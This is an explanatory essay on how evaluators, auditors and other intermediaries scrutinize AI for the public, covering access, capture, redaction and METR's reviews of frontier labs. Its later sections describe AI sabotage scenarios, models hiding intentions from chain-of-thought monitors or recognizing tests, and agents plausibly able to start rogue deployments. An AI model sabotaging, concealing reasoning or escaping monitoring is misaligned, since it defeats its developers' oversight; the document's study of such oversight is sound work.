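# Trusted intermediaries and public scrutiny of AI

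## Why the public relies on others to examine AI

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen job applicants, tax offices use it to select benefit claims to investigate, and people ask chatbots about their health. Hardly anyone affected by these systems can examine them, so people depend on intermediaries. An intermediary is a person or body that examines an AI system, or the company behind it, on behalf of people who cannot. Examples include a laboratory that tests a new model for dangerous abilities before its release, and a group of residents who question witnesses about how the police should use AI and then give a verdict.

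People need intermediaries to scrutinize AI, which means examining it in a way that can find faults, make them known and lead to a response. A tester who finds a flaw and may tell only the company has done useful work, but nobody outside knows about the flaw or can press for a repair. People also need the system to be legible, meaning described well enough that an outsider can form a reasoned view of what it does and how risky it is, even without being able to rerun the tests. The trouble with relying on intermediaries is that what they say can inform public scrutiny or replace it, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which is happening.

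### What an outsider cannot check

Anyone with an account can question a chatbot and notice a wrong answer, but even specialists learn little from testing the version on sale, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Filters around the product block dangerous requests, so a refusal may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or only that a filter caught the question. Limits on the number of queries can leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically sound result. Any danger that testers do find has also already reached the public, because the product is on the market.

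Some AI systems are never released to the public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer may use a dangerous model only in-house or offer it only to certain customers. When a company does publish test results, readers cannot tell the exact conditions under which it ran the tests, or whether it softened or omitted bad results.

People who never chose to use a system have even less information about it. The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to assess childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) recounts that when victims challenged the system, officials told them that they could not access the algorithm's inputs. Often people do not even know there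 is something to challenge. In a 2026 Rutgers survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants.

Trade secrecy is a large part of why the public relies on others to examine AI. Rivals of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) would like to know how it trained its models, and a skilled outsider can work out a surprising amount from small pieces of information. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, the numbers that show how likely a model rated each possible next word. From these alone, an expert may be able to infer the model's size and parts of its design.

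Full public disclosure would also create security and privacy risks. People who know how a safety filter fails can use that knowledge to get past it, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies already withhold details of how their models might assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The data behind a system can contain personal information, and releasing it to everyone would expose some of the people whom scrutiny is supposed to protect.

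These reasons are real, but people with something to hide can also use them as excuses. One common claim is that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. Busuioc and colleagues respond with a point from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that someone who "games" a credit score by getting out of debt has done what the score was meant to encourage. People can't game some other inputs at all, such as their past record. On this view, a system that is easy to cheat is often badly designed.

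Even if a company published everything about its AI, most readers would be little better able to judge it. Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, observes that people often do not know what information they want about a problem, and lack the background to use it when they get it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, write that testing also requires computing power, access to the model, test data, software to run and score the tests, and lasting funding. Even a public institute may lack some of these. In 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for an international test of AI agents and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models itself.

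### The main kinds of intermediary

An evaluator tests what an AI system can do and how it behaves, for instance by trying to get it to help with a cyberattack. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. An auditor examines an organization's records, practices and claims, and gives an opinion on whether the claims are true or the practices meet a standard. An audit can include evaluation, as it would in the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. Several of those authors work for organizations that evaluate AI or campaign for outside checks on it. An independent verification organization, as described in several US laws and bills, is a licensed outside body that checks AI systems against set criteria.

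Researchers sometimes get structured access, which lets approved outsiders use a model or dataset under set conditions. For example, a company might let researchers analyze parts of a model's inner workings through an interface without handing over the model.

An expert panel is a group of specialists whom a government or company appoints to advise it. A citizens' jury is a small group of residents, chosen by lot or to mirror the population, who hear witnesses, deliberate and give a verdict. In a data trust, trustees control data, or rights over it, and have a legal duty to act for the people concerned.

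The public sees only the published part of what an intermediary learns. Redaction, which removes information from a report before the public sees it, works against evidence transparency. Evidence transparency means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion, so that readers can judge it themselves. Brundage and colleagues accept a good deal of redaction and would give the full audit report only to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Everyone else could get a summary or a redacted version.

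### Expert authority and its critics

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that members of the public should not have to examine AI. (Richards works at IBM, which sells it.) In a common account of how people come to trust a technology, a person judges whether it is reliable, decides to accept the risk, uses it, and learns from what happens. For the public, they say, this process fails at every step. Most people cannot judge whether an AI system is reliable or say what its risks are. They cannot decline to use it either, because a bank or an employer has already made that choice, so their distrust does not cost a careless company any sales. They may not learn from the result, since they may never find out that AI was involved.

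People manage other complicated parts of life by trusting the system of rules and penalties around a product, and Knowles and Richards think the same can work for AI. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they say that such a system needs signs of trustworthiness with a definite meaning. Rule-breakers must suffer penalties that people can see, or the rules lose their force. Enforcers need real power, with checks on how they use it. Companies would document their systems in a standard form, expert auditors would read the documents, and past decisions would build up into something like case law. The public would get "the sanction of authority", an assurance from qualified people that a system deserves trust.

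Knowles and Richards reject the popular comparison between AI documentation and nutrition labels because they see little reason to think that ordinary people could interpret the documentation. They even suspect that explaining an AI system's inner workings to the public would erode trust by implying that every citizen ought to understand them. But they still see a role for citizens, whose lawsuits would help set the precedents that auditors later follow.

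Knowles and Richards's argument is theoretical, and they did not test it empirically. It also assumes that auditors have legal authority, which they usually lack today. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice that depends on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. Some of this is changing. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Until such rules take effect, Knowles and Richards's argument offers little support for trusting an evaluator invited by a company, because it relies on a regulator that mostly does not exist yet.

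In their analysis of secrecy in the draft of the European Union's AI Act, Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure, in which the public sees the actual documents and data, from communication, in which a company describes material that stays hidden. They object that AI policy has replaced disclosure with communication while still calling it "transparency". The company decides what to reveal and has a strong interest in how that material is described, and nobody outside the company checks whether its account is accurate.

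The technical form of this is explainable AI. A developer whose model is too complicated to follow, or too valuable to show, builds a simpler model that imitates it and offers that as the explanation. Busuioc and colleagues stress that the imitation is only approximate. It may give a factor more weight than the real model does, or use different factors altogether. Rudin points out that an explanation that matched the original perfectly would be the original, and nobody would need both. Two explanation methods can also pick out different factors as decisive for the same decision, so a company can choose the more flattering one. Computer scientists have shown that a model's owner can rig the explanation to hide bias from an auditor.

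Busuioc and colleagues argue that publishing source code and training data is useful even if ordinary people cannot read them, because journalists, academics and campaign groups can, and these groups act as "fire alarms" for everyone else, including regulators. Under the draft Act, regulators would have depended heavily on companies to report their own systems' failures, and confidentiality rules would have limited what the regulators could pass on.

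Knowles and Richards have no faith in explanations that a company writes for the public, and want qualified people with the power to act instead. Busuioc and colleagues share that distrust but want the underlying material released so that many people can use it. The two approaches can't always be combined, because Brundage and colleagues are surely right that some details of frontier AI should stay confidential. When they do, the auditor's report becomes a kind of communication too. It is a real improvement because the auditor has less at stake than the company, but readers still can't check the report against the confidential material.

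### Capture and information starvation

An intermediary can fail its public through capture, which means it comes to serve the interests of those it examines or those who appoint it. Money, dependence, politics or a shared outlook can cause this, even if no one offers a bribe or gives an order. Adan and colleagues cite work on "structural capture", in which researchers who rely on access to a company's computers or models feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose that access.

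An intermediary suffers from information starvation when it lacks the evidence it needs, either because someone withholds, delays or filters that evidence or because nobody collected it. Honest and able evaluators can suffer from it as badly as any others. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only question a model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, while white-box access opens them fully and lets the evaluator retrain the model. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access and little time. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access leads evaluators to miss dangerous abilities.

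An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a clean report, though real evaluators' rates may be quite different. Suppose a new AI system has a 30% chance of having a serious problem, and its evaluator finds 80% of existing problems and never raises a false alarm.

Among 1,000 such systems, 300 would have a serious problem, and the evaluator would find 240 of them and miss 60. Those 60 and the 700 sound systems would all get clean reports, for a total of 760. Someone who reads a clean report should therefore put the chance of a serious problem at 60 in 760, or about 8%. Without the report, the chance would be 30%, so the evaluation is useful.

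If the evaluator sees too little and finds only 40% of problems, it catches 120 and misses 180. Of the 880 clean reports, 180 are then wrong, so the chance of a problem after a clean report is about 20%.

If the evaluator is also captured, it still finds 120 problems but publishes only half of them, and the other 60 systems get clean reports. Of the 940 clean reports, 240 are then wrong, so a clean report lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that a system has a problem only from 30% to about 26%.

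| Evaluator | Problems found | Problems published | Clean reports | Clean reports that are wrong | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good access, publishes everything | 240 | 240 | 760 | 60 | 8% |
| Poor access, publishes everything | 120 | 120 | 880 | 180 | 20% |
| Good access, publishes half | 240 | 120 | 880 | 180 | 20% |
| Poor access, publishes half | 120 | 60 | 940 | 240 | 26% |

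If *p* is the chance of a problem before an evaluation and *d* is the share of problems that the evaluator both finds and publishes, the chance that a problem exists after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). With *p* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.8, that is 0.06 / 0.76, or about 0.08.

Of these two numbers, only *d* describes the evaluator's work, and a clean report does not reveal it. After a clean report, an evaluator that has good access but withholds half its findings leaves the reader with the same 20% risk as one that has poor access but reports honestly. A reader who assumes the remaining risk is 8% when it is 26% will underestimate the danger by a factor of three. Readers need to know what the evaluator saw and what it was free to publish before they can judge how much a clean report tells them.

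In one respect, real evaluators are less reliable than the example suggests. Charnock and colleagues note that hurried tests can also overstate a model's abilities, so an unfavorable report would not be certain proof of a problem either.

### Whom people want to do the checking

Most Americans want independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% held this view, while only 48% said the government should do the testing and 37% said each company should. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, so the public does not seem to see expert review as a substitute for disclosure.

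Fathom's *AI Governance*, based on a spring 2026 survey, also puts independent experts ahead, with 71% of respondents trusting them to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Fathom is not a neutral pollster, because it campaigns for independent verification organizations, which its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* calls a key component of its governance efforts. Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025) mentions Fathom's work on a model of these organizations for state legislatures. Fathom is a nonprofit and says that it takes no money from corporations. Gallup's similar figure gives some reason to believe the 71%, although Gallup asked about testing and Fathom about governing. Fathom's 2025 finding that 67% of Americans have a positive impression of independent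 verification organizations, which Kalkar and colleagues repeat, calls for more caution because Fathom promotes these organizations.

People agree less when a survey asks about particular institutions. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, based on an online poll of 1,000 adults in August 2026, found no consensus on who should monitor AI safety. An agency like the Food and Drug Administration came first with 23%, though the write-up doesn't make clear whether that is a share of all adults or only of daily AI users. An industry coalition got 18% and an international board of industry experts 13%, while 20% were not sure. Verasight asked people whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while the other 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

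## When it is reasonable to trust someone else's check

A poll can show whom Americans trust to check AI, but not whether those people deserve that trust. For decades, philosophers have asked how a non-expert can tell a good expert from a bad one, and whether experts who must explain themselves to the public do their work better or worse. They mostly had doctors, scientists and officials in mind, but the same difficulties arise when someone checks an AI system on other people's behalf.

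### Trust and trustworthiness

People can trust someone who is not trustworthy. In *How to trust intelligently*, the philosopher O'Neill (2013) calls trust well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the relevant matters. Whether to trust someone therefore depends on the task as well as the person. A laboratory that is good at testing whether a model can write malicious software may know nothing about bias in hiring.

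O'Neill wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, so she thinks that raising the level of trust is a foolish aim. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* she mentions the people who trusted too much when they gave their savings to Bernard Madoff, an American financier who stole the money.

The paper *Lying increases trust in science* gives another reason not to aim only for more trust. Openness about good news raises trust in science, but openness about bad news lowers it, so an institution that only wanted more trust could get it by lying. For the same reason, an AI evaluator that reported only successes might do well in a survey of trust.

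O'Neill's Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* applied her distinction to auditors. She said that audit and other forms of accountability can support trustworthiness and so indirectly help people to place trust intelligently, or to refuse it. Being able to refuse trust matters as much as being able to place it, and people can't use an auditor's public summaries to refuse trust if the summaries read much the same whether the audit went well or badly.

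### How a novice can choose between experts

It is hard to tell who is trustworthy when only another expert could check the work. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argued that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have his own reasons for thinking that the expert's are good. He was disagreeing with the philosopher John Hardwig, who had concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two experts who contradict each other. All five get weaker when the experts are few and share employers or funders, which is roughly the position of the people who test frontier AI.

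The novice can listen to the experts' arguments. Many of their statements will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check whether they are true. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never does, and can take this as a sign that the first knows more. This is risky because a practiced debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed than he is. It also requires an opposing expert, and if a company lets only one evaluator see its unreleased model, nobody else has the evidence to argue back.

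A novice can also count how many other experts agree. Here Goldman's warning is mathematical. Suppose that a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word. More generally, if *H* is some claim and expert X already believes it, then the agreement of expert Y is further evidence only if

P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(Y believes *H* | X believes *H*, and *H* is false).

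Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. For example, Y might have run a separate experiment, or looked hard for flaws in X's reasoning and found none.

In the invented example of 1,000 AI systems, the evaluator with good access gave 760 clean reports, of which 60, or about 8%, were wrong. If a second evaluator tests those 760 systems and finds 80% of the remaining problems, 712 systems pass both tests and 12 of them, or under 2%, still have a problem. If the second evaluator uses the same methods and has the same blind spots, it might find only 20% of the remaining problems. Then 48 of the 748 systems that pass, or about 6%, still have one. If it just repeats the first verdict, the share stays at about 8%. In all three cases, the public reads that two evaluators found nothing wrong.

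Credentials and the opinions of "meta-experts", who assess other experts, have the same weakness. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since established experts certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts those experts consider basic. In a small field, the people who vouch for an evaluator may well have trained or worked with its staff.

Evidence of bias is often the easiest kind to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An interest in the result can distort even an honest person's judgment. But this evidence helps a novice choose between experts only if one has such an interest and the other does not. If every evaluator depends on the same few companies for access or income, comparing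 their interests does not help. Goldman worried more about biases shared by a whole field, partly because novices find them harder to see. Researchers who compete for funds may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence. In AI, such a bias could run in either direction, since some funders want to hear that a model is safe and others support evaluators because they fear it is not.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some real knowledge, and the people she trains probably do too.

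An AI evaluator can build a record like this if it publishes predictions that later events can test. But warnings are hard to score, because if a company heeds one and changes the system, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. An assurance of safety may look correct for years only because nobody has tried to misuse the model, or because the harm went unnoticed.

Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". The philosopher Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more hopeful, partly because she set the public an easier task. Citizens have to find out what the trustworthy experts in a field agree on, rather than judge a dispute between two experts.

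Anderson ranks scientists who are active in the relevant research above those who only trained in the field, and places outsiders with a doctorate in something else lower. To judge honesty, she tells people to look for conflicts of interest, past misconduct, and habits such as quoting selectively or misrepresenting opponents. She also marks down scientists who avoid peer review or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. People can then look for consensus, such as in surveys of scientists and statements by scientific bodies. Anderson tried this on global warming and found it easy for anyone with an ordinary education and access to the Web. American opinion still lagged behind the science, and she looked to a better culture of political debate for a remedy.

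Her method suits climate science because many people work on it and publish their results. There may be no consensus about a new AI model, because only one or two outside groups have examined it. Her tests of honesty still apply to those groups.

### What openness can cost

Outsiders who find it hard to identify good experts might instead require experts to explain what they do. O'Neill doubted in 2002 that this would help, because people who know that everything they write will become public may shade the truth or write something bland. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks the damage goes further. His *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) argues that laypeople cannot assess many of an expert's real reasons, either because doing so takes training or because the expert cannot put them into words. A skilled pediatrician, for example, can see at a glance that a baby is seriously ill. Experts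 who must justify themselves to the public therefore come under pressure to use only reasons the public can follow, and they end up thinking more like beginners.

Nguyen describes three stages. Under light supervision, experts do what they would have done anyway and invent a reason for the paperwork. Under stricter supervision, they give up any action they cannot defend in public. In the worst case, they adopt the public measure as their own goal. One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how the US State Department rates other countries' efforts against sex trafficking. The department counts arrests and convictions, so a country that reduces trafficking by reducing poverty will look worse because it has fewer traffickers to convict.

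The same thing could happen to AI evaluators. An experienced tester may sense that a model is behaving oddly without having a test that proves it. If the public or a legislature judges her by a published score, she has a reason to work on improving that score instead of pursuing her hunch.

Nguyen largely accepts that other experts can check what the public cannot follow, and thinks experts do the least harm as overseers because they are least likely to misunderstand. His example is a philosophy department that sends its students' essays to another university's philosophers for assessment. That should reveal whether one department has gone wrong, but it will not reassure a legislator who suspects that the whole subject is worthless. Expert regulators are also open to capture. In Nguyen's words, appointing them moves the question of trust "up a level", because the public must then decide whether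 to trust the regulators.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher describes how people can have grounds to trust experts they cannot judge directly. Most people cannot judge a theoretical physicist, but they can see that bridges stay up, so they have grounds to trust the engineers. The engineers trust certain materials scientists, who in turn trust certain physicists. Some AI tests have a similarly visible result, such as whether a model broke into a computer. It is much harder to think of a visible result that would show whether a model would deceive its users in an untested situation.

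A further reply is that experts can publish their evidence without translating it for laypeople. Nguyen's strongest examples involve simple public measures, such as the share of a charity's money spent on overheads. Raw test results are different because most people will ignore them, while rival evaluators and academics can check them for mistakes. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has argued for evidence transparency in AI evaluation. Nguyen would answer that hostile readers can use the data too, as political opponents did when they harassed scientists who studied climate change and tobacco. That harm is real, but it seems a better reason to protect researchers from harassment than to hide the evidence.

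Nguyen still recommends public transparency as an occasional intervention, in which outsiders inspect the records for corruption or bias, and he thinks the case for it is unusually strong in machine learning. For example, developers of a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend must decide whether to include data on income and social class. Including it makes the predictions more accurate but can bring poorer people longer sentences. Developers cannot determine which choice is fair from their expertise in machine learning. Drawing on political theory, Pamuk warns in *Beyond Transparency* that both transparency and explanations of individual decisions can leave citizens dependent on AI experts. She wants a kind of explanation that serves public scrutiny instead.

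The philosopher Stephen John goes further. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), he denies that scientists have any basic duty to be open, transparent or even sincere. Moore (2018) explains the worry behind this using the emails that hackers took from British climate researchers in 2009. Many people have a false picture of how science works, so when they see scientists doing ordinary things that don't fit it, they may stop trusting sound findings. John would replace the duty of openness with a rule against "wishful speaking", roughly, asserting something because one would like it to be true or believed.

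Moore sees this as an old kind of paternalism. In a 1961 survey, 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis, and some cited unsupported fears of suicide. He points out that experts often do not trust laypeople, and that this matters at least as much as laypeople's distrust of experts. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* (2021), also rejects John's position, which he reads as allowing experts to lie to keep the public's trust.

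Even if John is right about climate science, his argument does not carry over easily to AI evaluators. He starts from a science that deserves trust and asks how it can avoid losing that trust. Outsiders do not yet know whether a new evaluator deserves trust, and openness is one of the few ways to find out.

### Four questions for any intermediary

These arguments suggest four questions that a member of the public, or a journalist on the public's behalf, can ask without any technical training.

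Whether it is reasonable to trust an intermediary depends partly on who chose it and who pays it. Goldman's cancer studies give enough reason to ask about the money. The choice matters because people will always disagree about who the experts are, an objection to expert rule that Holst and Molander take from the philosopher David Estlund. Whoever appoints the intermediary settles that disagreement for everyone else. Choosing ordinary citizens by lot does not remove the difficulty, and the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to asking the public to defer blindly to such panels.

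Whether it is reasonable to trust an evaluator depends partly on what the evaluator could see. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have no reason to doubt him until you open your eyes and find that he is wearing a blindfold. An evaluator with too little information is in a similar position, and the public won't know unless someone discloses it.

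Outsiders should ask what an intermediary could publish, because nearly all the evidence that Goldman and Anderson recommend depends on publication. Without it, there are no arguments to compare and no predictions to score. Given Nguyen's warning, outsiders should ask for the evidence and the limits of the work in a form that other experts can use, and be wary of a single score.

Whether it is reasonable to trust an intermediary's check depends on who can check the intermediary and whether anyone acts on its findings. Each new overseer must also be trusted, so someone outside the arrangement must be able to catch mistakes rather than merely repeat the first verdict. If no company, regulator or court responds to a finding, the work falls short of scrutiny.

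A good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to another, because the public benefits only if every stage succeeds. If an AI system has a serious fault, the evaluator must be willing to look for it, see enough to find it and be free to publish it, and then someone must act. If publication has a 10% chance of success and each of the other three stages has a 90% chance, the chance that the fault comes to light and leads to a response is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. Making the other three stages perfect would raise it only to 10%, while increasing the chance of publication alone to 50% would raise it to 36%.

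In practice, these stages affect each other. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may lose its access, and one that depends on a company's money may never ask for the access it needs.

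## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. In the summer of 2025 it began reviewing documents that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had agreed to show it. By October 2026, six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices. The public did not gain similar access. METR found the 2025 redactions small and reasonable, but in November 2026 Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

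Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, but METR still depends on AI companies. According to METR's home page, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon are partners in pilot risk assessments and have given it access and tokens. Companies measure the use of a model in tokens, which are small pieces of text, so free tokens amount to free use.

### Reviewing Anthropic's own case

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, would commit sabotage. It defined sabotage as actions a model takes by itself, against its developers' intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison its successor's training data or copy itself out of the company's computers. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible, and asked METR to check the argument.

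A small team began work on METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on August 20 and published it on October 28. The team read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of data from Anthropic's tests. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its analysis would rest on, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that the reasoning METR could read was the model's own and not a summary.

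A company could answer such a list of questions wrongly, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR privately contact them and other employees. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account did not substantially conflict with the company's answers, but this is only mild reassurance. METR could not publish the answers.

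The checklist did lead to a correction that no reader of the public report could have prompted. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes suspicious-looking reasoning, a model may learn to leave that reasoning out but still act on it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

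METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It mainly disagreed about how much a clean chain of thought proves. Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, or learn to recognize a test, without writing about either in its chain of thought. Good behavior in tests would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model, so its confidence fell only slightly.

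Anthropic had also asked METR to judge the redactions. They covered technical details, such as how the company filters training data, and Anthropic had marked each one in the text. METR thought that publishing the details could help competitors and that the public lost little without them. Because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also reviewed METR's own text before publication, but made no changes. According to METR, the two sides understood that this review was meant to catch leaks, not to approve conclusions, but the understanding was informal and protects an evaluator only as long as the company honors it.

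The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier version listed six and 17, and Anthropic fixed some of the problems between the two versions. The fixes improved Anthropic's report, but the final review makes the company's case look as if it needed less correction than it did.

METR handled this better in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted version. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of another Anthropic report, one of the text as METR first received it and one of the text with its expected corrections, and told readers to rely on the first review.

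In that first review, METR harshly criticized Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff, and METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. A newspaper report that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been true but could have left out the most important criticism. Much of Anthropic's case also rested on internal evidence that it never published, and METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether leaving it out was appropriate.

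### Four companies that could leave silently

In all of these reviews, METR responded to an argument that Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR instead chose its own question and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether the AI agents used inside these companies, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

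The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about the model's capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

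The word "plausibly" matters because METR had not caught any group of agents doing this. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, an introduction for a wider audience, dropped the word and stated that models now had the means, motive and opportunity at all four companies.

Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports to companies for approval. This time no company could approve or block the public report. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company decided which of its confidential information METR could release, and METR then wrote the public version. A week before publication, it sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response.

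METR acknowledged that any company could have left silently at any time before approving the release of its information. Four companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth started and left. A company that had just read an alarming private report about itself would have had the most reason to leave, so the companies that remain in a report like this may look safer than the industry as a whole.

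METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it contested them only for fairly strong reasons. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a customer or regulator might badly want to know which company was doing worst. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

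This last practice may be ordinary care, but it is fair only if METR also dropped flattering claims that were hard to defend, and outsiders can't tell whether it did. METR said its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. That is a mild form of the dependence that can lead to capture, and the public knows about it only because METR disclosed it. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public.

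METR did not have the freedom to publish without approval in all of its later work. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, based mainly on information from Anthropic, with a few tests that METR ran over ten business days. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

### Measuring how fast Anthropic is speeding up

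METR's next large project was about AI that helps build better AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has had time to test for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, estimated how much AI had sped up AI research and development at Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from August 12 to October 29 and occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyze the data.

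METR studied Anthropic itself in this project, so the scale from black-box to white-box access does not fit. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Records and staff are more useful than a model's internals for answering a question about the speed of research. Anthropic could still refuse individual requests, although Brinsa adds that the access went beyond what METR had expected.

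Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main evidence METR could publish comes from an index that combines many standard tests into one score. METR measured how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and divided the later rate by the earlier one.

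| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
| The same scores, analyzed in other ways | – | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | – |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how hard the tasks are give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A rate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic may also have had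 an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later rise look larger than it was.

METR could not determine why the figure for all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than other companies' are. Anthropic's staff gave a far higher number in an informal poll, answering on average that AI made them 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The poll also measured something different, since a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

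METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. If the pace doubled and the causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its earlier level. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times with METR's low figure and 2.6 times with its high one. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the change was due to AI, and one researcher there thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

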